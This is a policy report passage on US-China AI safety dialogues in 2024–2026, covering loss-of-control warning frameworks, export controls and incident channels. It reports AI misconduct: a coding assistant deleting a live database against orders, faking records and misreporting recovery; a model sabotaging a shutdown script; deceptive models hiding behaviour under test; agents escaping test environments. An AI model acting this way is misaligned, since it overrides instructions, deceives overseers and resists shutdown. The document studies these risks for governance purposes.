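Experts can agree on how a harm would happen without agreeing on who deserves to govern. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio (2026), is a partial precedent. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, gave technical feedback on the report, which endorses no particular policy. The Chinese-language CISS commentary proposes the report's three risk categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) as a framework for talks between Washington and Beijing. People who disagree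 about either government can still classify an escaped agent as a malfunction and a forged order to attack as misuse.

Graylin describes a more practical proposal from a session at the Shanghai conference. Countries would keep their own laws but share a vocabulary for incidents, a format for reporting them and thresholds for deciding which are urgent. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while expecting to remain adversaries. Graylin acknowledges sceptics' fear that cooperating with Beijing on safety could lend respectability to its content rules. He thinks they are right about China's motives but wrong about the consequences, because a shared vocabulary would give each side something it could check.

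His answer works for incidents between states. Reporting that an agent left a test at 14:05 and reached a foreign network at 14:20 does not require a view on censorship. The experts can treat forged evidence the same way if they ask only where a recording came from and whether someone altered it.

The CISS commentary goes further and suggests that countries make their systems for tracing and watermarking AI-generated content work together, and coordinate their responses to disinformation and deepfakes. Coordination would revive the political dispute, because someone would have to decide what counts as disinformation. A watermark can simply show viewers that content was made with AI, but one that also identifies the user's account could lead the police to a satirist. A careful forger would use a tool that adds no watermark. In a crisis, it would be more useful for governments to digitally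 sign their genuine statements, which requires no agreement about anyone else's speech.

A joint threat model could cover covert campaigns by one country to manipulate opinion in another, since both governments object to being the target. Including domestic persuasion would require the two sides to discuss what citizens are entitled to hear. Entrenchment of power cannot be separated from legitimacy, because the harm is that rulers escape the checks that ought to bind them. A joint text that left out entrenchment should disclose the omission, or readers might assume that the two useful pathways it covers are the whole danger.

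For the disputed pathways, the two sides could use the method of the Brookings and CISS glossaries. Each side would write its own model of the same invented case, including what it counts as a safeguard, and the two sides would then compare their models. An American reader who found a content filter among the Chinese safeguards could ask what would happen if the filter deleted the engineer's post. A Chinese reader could ask what the Americans would do about the crowd outside the consulate while journalists were still checking the video.

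## Talks on loss of control in Shanghai and Beijing

In April 2026, three Americans argued in China that an AI system its operators could not stop would endanger any government, whatever its views on censorship or elections. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who twice served on the National Security Council staff, works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Karson Elmgren studies China at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and used to work at OpenAI. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) write in *Ahead of Beijing* that they went as researchers and policy practitioners, not as government representatives.

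### Six days in April

They arrived in Shanghai on 22 April and left Beijing six days later, about two weeks before Trump and Xi met there. They spoke at the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University and at the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing. They also held private meetings with researchers, officials and company representatives, so some of the conversations were closer to Track 1.5 than to Track 2.

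Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained how developers could use several layers of monitoring, including other AI systems, to supervise models too complex for people to check alone. Kelly presented a method from intelligence work for spotting early signs of trouble.

Kelly and colleagues concluded that the two countries had a basis for a structured dialogue. They do not name the Chinese people they met or quote their replies, so this is the judgment of three people who had gone to China to argue for such a dialogue.

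The best public evidence of the Chinese response comes from a session at Fudan on 25 April, which the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance describes in *Shanghai Forum 2026 Sub-Forum* (2026). Elmgren said that AI could monitor AI, and compared this to the Chinese idiom "using barbarians to govern barbarians". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, a regular in the Brookings and European dialogues, said that AI risks were global and systemic, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity. She wanted governments to manage them together instead of talking about competition. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University said that Americans concentrated on models and Chinese on applications, but that the two approaches might converge. Zhao Minghao of Fudan suggested joint work on disinformation and cybercrime.

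None of them rejected Elmgren's concern, but the published accounts do not show that any of them took it up. Xiao and Zhao named dangers that come mainly from people misusing AI. Lu's distinction may help explain this, because someone who thinks of AI as a set of applications has less reason to worry about what a general-purpose model might do by itself.

The visitors named the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July as their next opportunity. Xi spoke there about loss of control, and DigiChina contributors noted that he also called for early warning, risk monitoring and emergency response. His remarks resemble Kelly's proposal, but he had already raised the risk of losing control of future technologies at a Politburo study session in January, three months before the visit.

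### A warning system from the Cold War

Kelly had written his framework with two colleagues. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) drew on interviews, two crisis exercises, and four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers.

They give three technical reasons to expect problems. First, a system can learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing. In one experiment, a program learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the program ran past it, because it had learned to go right rather than to collect coins. Second, a model's knowledge is spread across its whole network, so its developers cannot easily inspect it for dangerous tendencies. Third, safety training can fail. Models that researchers had trained to deceive kept doing so afterwards, and some became better at recognising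 tests and hiding the behaviour.

The framework distinguishes between losing control *of* an AI system, when it bypasses its safeguards, and losing control *to* AI, through the gradual handover that the Singapore Consensus also describes. It illustrates both by comparing AI to the Soviet Union, whose citizens gave up their freedoms to a party that eventually existed mainly to preserve itself. The comparison would be awkward to make in Beijing, and Kelly and his companions do not mention whether they made it there.

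American analysts developed "indications and warning" during the Cold War to detect preparations for an attack. An indicator is something to watch for, such as troops massing at a border, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. The framework has seven indicators for AI: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that only looked right in training, and drift away from safe behaviour. The evidence determines a warning level.

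| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
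| 5 | Failed controls, corrections that do not work, harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and one of their examples shows why it would be hard to agree on one. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite orders to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The case involved deception, concealment and real harm, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also see a rudimentary form of self-preservation in it. The scale's wording leaves unclear whether Level 4 requires all of its conditions or any one of them. If one is enough, the world reached Level 4 in 2025, but if all are required, this isolated incident reaches only Level 3, for which two indicators together are enough. Washington and Beijing could therefore adopt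 the same scale and still disagree about whether there was an emergency.

Some of the framework's evidence is stronger than the rest. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 early trials. Clearer instructions made sabotage less common, but some models still did it. The framework also counts the security flaws that researchers found in about 12 per cent of 7,700 AI-written files. Faulty code is a real problem, but programmers wrote it long before AI, and counting it as loss of control makes loss of control look more common than it is.

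The framework's advice to governments is mostly to prepare, by agreeing in advance on who does what at each warning level and having developers keep monitoring models after release. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* likewise recommends comprehensive emergency protocols. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would have the Department of Energy evaluate the risk. Kelly and his co-authors leave specific countermeasures to later publications and acknowledge that by Level 4 a dangerous system may already be in wide use and acting faster than people can respond.

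The method's origins could be a problem in China. The US military defines an indication as information about a potential enemy's intentions, and a former FBI agent was offering the method to Chinese experts. Each country could still run its own warning system and exchange only its assessments, much as armies can compare safety standards without inspecting each other's weapons.

### The Safe AI Forum's tour, and Carnegie's quieter talks

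In March 2026, the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, discussed with Chinese experts what states could promise each other about loss of control and how they would check that those promises were kept. This is a harder problem than watching for loss of control, which a country can do on its own.

The Safe AI Forum's delegation began its visit at Peking University on 3 March. More than 20 Chinese and American experts discussed AI threats, international agreements and prospects for cooperation that year, according to iGCU's *Exchange Event with the Scholar Delegation from the U.S. Safe AI Forum* (2026). Three days later the delegation visited Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), where the audience included experts from CnAISDA and the state think tank CAICT (I-AIIG, 2026). Three visiting researchers presented designs for agreements on extreme risks. Xiao Qian told them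 that discussions around the world were moving from abstract principles to more institutionalised cooperation.

Nearly 20 people discussed the subject in more detail at Fudan on 10 March. Megan Cansfield and Ben Norman argued that different AI risks need different kinds of agreement. Sabrina Shih compared three ways for China and the United States to verify each other's conduct, which CGAIG lists as "oversight-based, proof-based, and infrastructure-based". Judging by their names, these involve inspections by people, technical proof of a specific claim, and monitoring of chips or data centres. The first probably requires the most access to a rival's laboratories, and the other two depend more on technology that both sides would have to trust.

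Emmie Hine, also of the Safe AI Forum, recommended ways for China to regulate frontier AI. Her recommendations may be the tour's most practical contribution, since CAICT helps write Chinese standards and its staff had heard her present similar research at Tsinghua. Gao Qiqi of Fudan expressed concern about artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking, and urged all countries to take it seriously. CGAIG reports "preliminary consensus" on follow-up actions but does not list them.

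Scott Singer convenes the Carnegie Endowment's dialogues, but no agenda, list of participants or outcome is public. Carnegie's researchers have written in detail about CnAISDA, which would be a natural counterpart, but that does not show that it takes part. The clearest guide to Carnegie's thinking is *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), which it published on 13 May. The article argues for official talks because of the risk of misuse, including AI-enabled attacks on banks. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren published their case for talks on loss of control the same day, so Americans close to these dialogues disagreed about which danger to put first.

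### What rivals can safely tell each other

Talking about safety can help a rival build better AI. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), written for IAPS, lists subjects that avoid this as far as possible. Elmgren, Heide and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum all advised on it, so the people behind the 2026 visits already knew the problem well.

The list addresses two dangers, proliferation and unintended disclosure. Proliferation means passing on knowledge of how to build AI that is useful for attack, or for both civilian and military purposes. Unintended disclosure means revealing existing AI capabilities that a country's government would prefer to keep secret.

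| Subject | Usually safe to discuss | Better kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety practices | Lessons from risk assessments, audits and red-teaming | Audit details that expose a model's design or training data |
| National rules | Whether one regulator works better than several | Dangers seen in unreleased models |
| International rules | Red lines and possible new institutions | Secret experiments that support a proposed rule |
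| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | What researchers should and should not publish | How a company guards its model's parameters |
| Routes to accidents and misuse | Published research | Faults found in unreleased systems |
| Technical safety methods | Methods that make AI safer but not more useful | Methods that do both |
| Safety tests | How to test whether a model could evade control | How to test its skill with weapons |

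How AI accidents could happen is one subject that experts from both countries can discuss safely. Suppose they discuss an AI agent that manages an electricity grid. Its developers rewarded it for reducing alarms, and it learned to switch them off instead of repairing faults. The experts could use the published coin experiment to explain the mistake, then discuss which warning signs an operator would see and when a person should take over. They would not have to describe a real grid or an unreleased model, and both sides would leave better able to prevent such an accident.

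Even in this conversation, the topics people raise can reveal information. If the Americans kept returning to cyberattacks, their counterparts might infer, rightly or wrongly, that an American laboratory had built a model with new hacking capabilities. Organisers could reduce this problem by choosing the scenarios in advance from public research.

Details of training are not safe to share. Many developers ask people to compare a model's answers and then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. If an engineer explained how her company selects these people, words their instructions and uses their judgements, a rival could use her advice to make its model refuse dangerous requests more reliably. The rival could also use it to make the model better at following a general's orders or writing software for an attack. The engineer could safely say that her company uses human feedback, which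 is public knowledge, but not what makes its method work better than others.

Guest and Williams recommend three kinds of technical research that should add little to a model's usefulness. Power aversion discourages a system from seeking money or influence it doesn't need, anomaly detection flags unusual behaviour, and multi-agent safety aims to prevent harm when AI systems interact. They give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs contributed to a sudden fall in financial markets. The case for sharing multi-agent research freely is weaker now that companies want agents to work in groups, because a method that stops agents from interfering with one another may also make the group more productive.

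The distinction between safety tests that are safer to share and those that are riskier has also become less clear. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, evaluators often have to make it better at the task. Explaining how to test for help with biological weapons could therefore teach a rival how to get such help from a model. Guest and Williams considered it safer to share tests of whether a model can escape supervision, since an attacker would have less use for that ability. They noted, though, that these tests could also help people build better agents. In 2026, however, AI agents got out of test environments by exploiting software faults, so a test of whether a model can escape may now also measure its ability to hack.

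The IAPS brief does not weigh these risks against the benefits of sharing. A safety method that makes a rival's AI both stronger and less likely to cause a disaster could still be worth sharing, because the disaster might cross borders. But any American who described a training method to Chinese colleagues in September 2026 would have had trouble defending it politically at home. That month, the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of leading American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless.

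### A common danger or a demand for restraint?

Rivals can discuss loss of control without accusing each other of bad intentions, because the threat is a system that its own makers can no longer control. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, thinks Beijing is paying more attention to the safety of general-purpose models as Chinese ones approach the frontier. Lu sees AI safety as one of the few areas where the two countries' interests may begin to overlap.

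Some prominent Chinese experts already make the case in public. On 30 April, two days after the Americans left Beijing, Xue Lan joined US scholars at a meeting on Capitol Hill, chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, to warn of potential existential risks. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) describes the event. In February, Zeng Yi argued in an interview with a People's Daily commentator that safety should come first in the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The state-run newspaper China Daily published excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline. The newspaper noted that the views were not necessarily its own, but its editors evidently considered the argument acceptable to print.

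Officials may still find the subject too speculative. Graylin and colleagues expect proposals about loss of control to win little support in China because regulators there focus on content, and they think joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse has better prospects. The concept is also hard to define, as the two Brookings-Tsinghua glossaries showed. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 scenarios. It reports in *All Governances Papers* that some definitions include failures in today's systems, while others implicitly cover only far more advanced AI.

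In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili, Kelly's co-author, responds to the criticism that loss of control is speculative by describing it as a gradual erosion of human oversight that has already begun. The agent escapes of 2026 are a more persuasive response, because the agents entered real systems and officials in both countries know about them. The escapes do not show that people could lose control permanently, but a government can want a warning when an agent escapes without believing that permanent loss is possible.

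The second objection is that talk of loss of control leads to demands for restraint. On 12 September 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed. Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down, and he wrote in an essay that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. In the same essay he called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

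In China, the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Reports differ on what he was rejecting. ABC News presents his words as a reply to the call to hold China back, while Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) links them to the proposed slowdown and does not mention the chip restrictions. Guo's quoted remarks mention neither the slowdown nor the chip restrictions.

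Amodei had asked for China's cooperation and also for measures to keep China behind, so the response is weak evidence of how Beijing would receive an equal slowdown on both sides. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, describing Beijing's point of view, asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting access to computing power. Trump was not interested in slowing down either. The day before Guo spoke, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down calls for his administration to intervene.

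Talks on loss of control are therefore more promising when the proposed remedy is monitoring or reporting rather than a slowdown. Kelly's warning levels would require little of either government until an emergency, whereas Beall's case for restraint is open to the same suspicion as Amodei's. Misuse remains the easier place to start because the two sides already accept that they have a common enemy. Samm Sacks, who had attended Track 2 talks in China that summer, suggested to NPR that the two governments simply signal at a high level that they need to work together on AI safety, cyber risk and biological risk, which would not require either to slow down.

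## The digital economy dialogue: what trade and technology experts could agree

The US-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy covers both AI safety and American controls on chip exports. The National Committee on US-China Relations founded it in 2019 with a Chinese cybersecurity forum. The China-US Green Fund has been the Chinese partner since 2022, according to the National Committee, and the partners send each round's text to government agencies in both countries. The agenda included AI in December 2019, shifted to software, data and semiconductors in 2021 and 2022, and included AI again in December 2023.

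The eighth round took place in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led the Americans. Xu Lin, who chairs the Green Fund and once worked at China's main economic planning agency, led the Chinese. Other delegates included an insurance executive, a consultant, and officers of technology trade associations in both countries. Xiao Qian of CISS, who takes part in the Brookings and European dialogues, also attended.

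None of the listed delegates worked for a leading AI developer. The Chinese team had grown from 10 to 16 people in a year, while the American team had shrunk from 11 to 8.

### What the delegates recommended in Beijing

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* records the delegates' conclusions. It starts with the past year's trade measures, which both sides thought had hurt both economies. The Americans accepted that China's controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, affected US chip and defence companies. The Chinese accepted that their own companies could lose market share because of the controls. Chinese participants described the controls as a response to American limits on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, but the text attributes this explanation only to them.

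The delegates wanted both governments to separate civilian goods from military ones and speed up approval of the civilian ones, including chips and rare earths.

On semiconductors, they expected Washington to keep restricting the most advanced AI chips but to allow some exports of less advanced ones. They agreed that the restrictions had at first slowed Chinese AI, and that leading Chinese companies had responded by speeding up their research and making increasingly capable chips of their own. They recommended replacing broad restrictions with permits for uses that do not affect national security. They also proposed a joint technical body to clarify the criteria for export licences and how a company could get off a control list.

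Such permits would be hard to enforce, because the same data centre can train a medical model and then a hacking tool. The delegates suggested technology for tracing supply chains, but that would show where a chip went, not how its owner used it.

The AI section notes the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. The delegates thought the two countries could realistically make their testing methods compatible in the near term without adopting the same standards. Their main recommendations on AI risk were:

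- a norm against cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres and critical infrastructure
- joint promotion of AI red lines at the United Nations and elsewhere, with countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore invited to discuss extreme risks
- official talks on AI safety and security, focused on compatible testing methods
- a high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading laboratories and safety experts, protected from political pressures between the two countries.

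The last proposal came six months before Kelly, Beall and Elmgren argued for similar talks in Shanghai and Beijing. It shows that people from trade and industry would endorse a dialogue on the subject, although Xiao and another AI governance specialist from Tsinghua also attended. The delegates did not define loss of control or suggest who should convene the dialogue.

The agreement covers common standards for 6G mobile networks, then contact between governments. The delegates called official talks on the digital economy inadequate, inconsistent and politically constrained. They wanted to keep at least the current number of Track 2 dialogues and link them formally to official talks in 2026. They also wanted company participation and contact points that would survive a change of government. They suggested a separate AI dialogue about commercial uses and business practice.

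### How the earlier texts differ

In every round since the winter of 2022, the delegates have asked Washington for some way to sell advanced chips to Chinese civilian users. The most detailed proposal is in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2023), from the fifth round. Under it, a few Chinese users, for example in the life sciences, would accept audits to prove that they used the chips only for civilian work. The delegates pointed to the American accounting regulator's reviews of financial records in China as a model for on-site checks.

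| Round | AI | Advanced chips | Views attributed to one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth, online, December 2022 and February 2023 | No separate section | A pilot scheme for audited civilian users | Americans fear helping China's military; Chinese fear losing their supply |
| Sixth, Suzhou, December 2023 | A shared glossary, Track 1.5 consultations and reviews of models' risks | No national-security restrictions on AI chips, apparently within agreed areas of cooperation | Chinese tie AI cooperation to chip exports; Americans ask China to stop preventing foreign businesspeople from leaving |
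| Seventh, Washington, October 2024 | A Chinese AI safety institute, with US support for its joining the international network | Looser controls for civil use, with checks on users | Each side lists the other government's restrictions |
| Eighth, Beijing, October 2025 | Talks on testing methods and loss of control | Permits for uses that do not affect national security | Chinese call rare-earth controls reciprocal |

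The eighth round's 2025 text contains fewer grievances than its predecessors. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), from the seventh round, gave each side a long paragraph on the other government's restrictions. The American paragraph covered censorship and limits on foreign ownership, and the Chinese one covered export controls and the threatened ban on TikTok. The tone may have softened a year later partly because Trump and Xi met in South Korea during the eighth round and agreed to delay several trade measures.

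There is no clear public record of a ninth round in 2026. A record may still appear, since the text of the December 2023 meeting was published only the following April. A separate US-China economic dialogue met in April 2026, with the National Committee's chair, Charlene Barshefsky, leading the Americans, according to the Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance's *2026 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Convened in Shanghai* (2026).

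### The dispute over "chips for safety"

"Chips for safety" is a proposed exchange in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. The clearest Chinese case for linking the two is in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2024), from the sixth round. The Chinese side believed that the most fruitful cooperation on AI would also require agreement on "critical adjacent issues", including cross-border data and the scope of American export restrictions. Companies need advanced chips to train large models, and at the time only firms based in the United States supplied them.

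This is a milder position than demanding chips in return, but it has a similar effect on the agenda. It also reflects a suspicion that safety is an excuse for holding China back. Jewish World Review reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts talks on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but only if they are reciprocal and limited in scope. She warns against making AI security an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

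The two governments ran into this problem at their first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* says that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship. Diplomats with that aim would have little reason to leave out export controls, one of the main sources of tension.

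Scott Singer, who wrote the Carnegie article, thinks Washington should reject the exchange in 2026 as it did in 2024. The exchange is also unequal in practice, because the chips would keep working even if the promise were broken, and Washington would find it hard to check whether a Chinese laboratory had kept it.

Other Americans believe that their country's lead in AI makes the technology safer. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under President Biden, wants to combine narrow safety talks with tighter controls. He expects China to use the talks to seek concessions that would help it catch up. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models matched American ones, companies in both countries would rush their releases and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic competes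 with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially from tighter controls.

Paul Triolo, a delegate in the digital economy dialogue, objects that Anthropic does not explain how safety talks would survive the tighter controls it wants. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider easing controls in exchange for cooperation on safety. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and points out that they did not stop China from building powerful AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would use trade as a threat instead of a reward. He thinks Washington must be ready to restrict trade to get an agreement with China on the pace of AI development.

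One can also favour looser controls and still oppose the exchange, as Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander do. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular talks between technical experts in which neither side gives something up in return for the other's actions, with any talks on export controls held separately. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, adds that Chinese authorities do not want to depend on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. If he is right, offering chips would gain Washington less than either supporters or opponents of the exchange assume. There is some evidence for his view. Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, but eight months later the licensed chips were still not moving, according to Stan (2026), in *The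 last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

In 2025 the digital economy delegates dealt with the dispute by recommending chip permits and safety talks in separate sections and making neither a condition of the other. The Chinese could keep asking for chips, and the Americans did not have to offer them in return for cooperation on safety. But the American team included people from business and consulting and nobody with McGuire's views, so its support for looser controls is weak evidence of what Washington would accept.

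Officials have since tested whether safety talks can go ahead without a concession on chips. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the September 2026 talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China took part anyway, which is evidence that it does not strictly require a chip concession before discussing safety. It may have hoped for gains elsewhere, though, because the AI discussion was part of wider trade negotiations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Jay Kimmel, the former diplomat, had recommended leaving export controls to economic channels, but the two governments used an economic channel to discuss AI safety and left chip controls out.

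In November the US Commerce Department tightened the controls in the same week that Trump was due to meet Xi in China. The new rule restricts exports to data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing power to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, including China (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026, summarising CNN's report). The delegates had advised basing permits on what a customer does, but the rule depends on where the customer is based.

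### Recommendations that governments later adopted

Several official decisions match what the delegates recommended, but nothing public shows that the dialogue caused any of them.

| Recommendation | What governments did | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Start official AI talks before the Seoul summit of May 2024 (sixth round) | Held them in Geneva that month | Weak: Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks before the delegates met |
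| Consider a Chinese AI safety institute (seventh round) | Chinese institutions formed the network CnAISDA | None public, and other experts wanted one too |
| Start official talks on AI safety (eighth round) | Trump and Xi agreed to them in May 2026 | None public beyond the delivery of the text to both governments |
| Allow chips for uses that do not affect security (eighth round) | Washington approved limited H200 sales, then tightened other rules | Weak: the delegates already expected some exports |

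The official talks also only partly match what the delegates proposed. The delegates wanted the two governments to compare testing methods, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In September the governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That resembles the delegates' call for lasting contact points, though they had not proposed an incident channel.

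Neither government is known to have accepted the norm against attacking data centres and critical infrastructure. Delegates at the seventh round had gone further, suggesting that each country rule out planting malware in the other's critical digital systems. They argued that a complete ban would be easier to verify than a partial one, as with the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The comparison is doubtful, because inspectors could count missiles and launchers, while malware is designed to stay hidden.

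### The Track 1.5 meeting of August 2026

The Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, hosted a Track 1.5 dialogue for about 40 people in Beijing on 25 August 2026. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) lists officials from Chinese ministries and local governments alongside scholars. The Americans came from "strategic and business circles". The published reports name no serving US official, so the meeting was official mainly on the Chinese side.

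The day before, the Americans met Wang Huning, one of China's most senior leaders. This gave them better access to the Chinese leadership than a text sent to government agencies could. A monthly brief from the CGCC (2026), a Chinese business chamber in the United States, describes the visit as partly preparation for Xi's trip to Washington in September.

AI received much less attention in the third Track 1.5 Dialogue than in the digital economy dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) lists AI among the areas for cooperation, along with trade, healthcare and food security. Liu Haixing, who heads the International Department, named tourism, agriculture and law enforcement among the fields for closer exchanges, but Feng's account of Liu's list does not include AI. The Americans raised the risks of AI with Wang. These accounts come from Chinese state media,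 which may have left out a more detailed discussion.

Christopher Nixon Cox, a grandson of President Nixon, made the most specific published remark on AI. He told China Daily that there were "many things with AI that we can agree on", such as preventing it from harming children (*Dialogue seeks tangible results in Sino-US ties*, 2026). Neither government would object to that aim, but the article contains no proposal for how they might pursue it together.

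## Whether the dialogues changed what governments did

Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who has taken part in Track 2 talks on military AI, makes the boldest claim for the unofficial dialogues. He credits them with a statement on nuclear weapons that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed in November 2024. Whether he is right depends partly on the order in which governments acted.

### The official record

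| Date and place | What the two governments did | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Held their first official talks on AI | When they would meet again |
| November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | How far AI may shape the information behind that decision |
| 13–15 May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi agreed to establish a dialogue on AI between their governments | Agenda, participants and date |
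| 20 September 2026, New York | Discussed AI during trade talks | What they said about it |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | Agreed on a regular AI dialogue, with a round due in November, and a channel for AI incidents | Who would staff the channel, and what counts as an incident |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary | How this would work |

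After Geneva, the governments did not formally discuss AI risks for two years, according to AI Safety in China. The Beijing summit raised the prospect of new talks, but the Chinese announcement gave no details of the agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements and expected them to begin within four to eight weeks. China never confirmed that timetable, and the talks began after about 18 weeks.

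The talks took place in New York, where Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. China's commerce ministry later called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, Global Times reports, though the two countries had already met in Geneva. He Lifeng and Bessent led the AI discussion themselves, according to China Central Television. They were far more senior than the diplomats who met in Geneva, but both were there to negotiate about trade.

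The leaders' agreement followed within a week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on AI's "risks and benefits". The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News reported no major breakthroughs, but quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the working-level arrangements might make the relationship more durable. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report.

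### The round due in November

Expectations for the next round were modest. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He suggested technical exchanges on assessing loss-of-control risks and testing systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, did not think arms control was a suitable model yet, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the speakers hoped the two countries would start a structured, continuing dialogue in November and set up some way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Kyle Chan, who had proposed a hotline in his Brookings-Tsinghua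 essay, considered both feasible.

Bessent was more ambitious in a speech on 10 November. The ChinaTechNews report says he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping decisions under human control. China's public summary did not list those subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a separate date.

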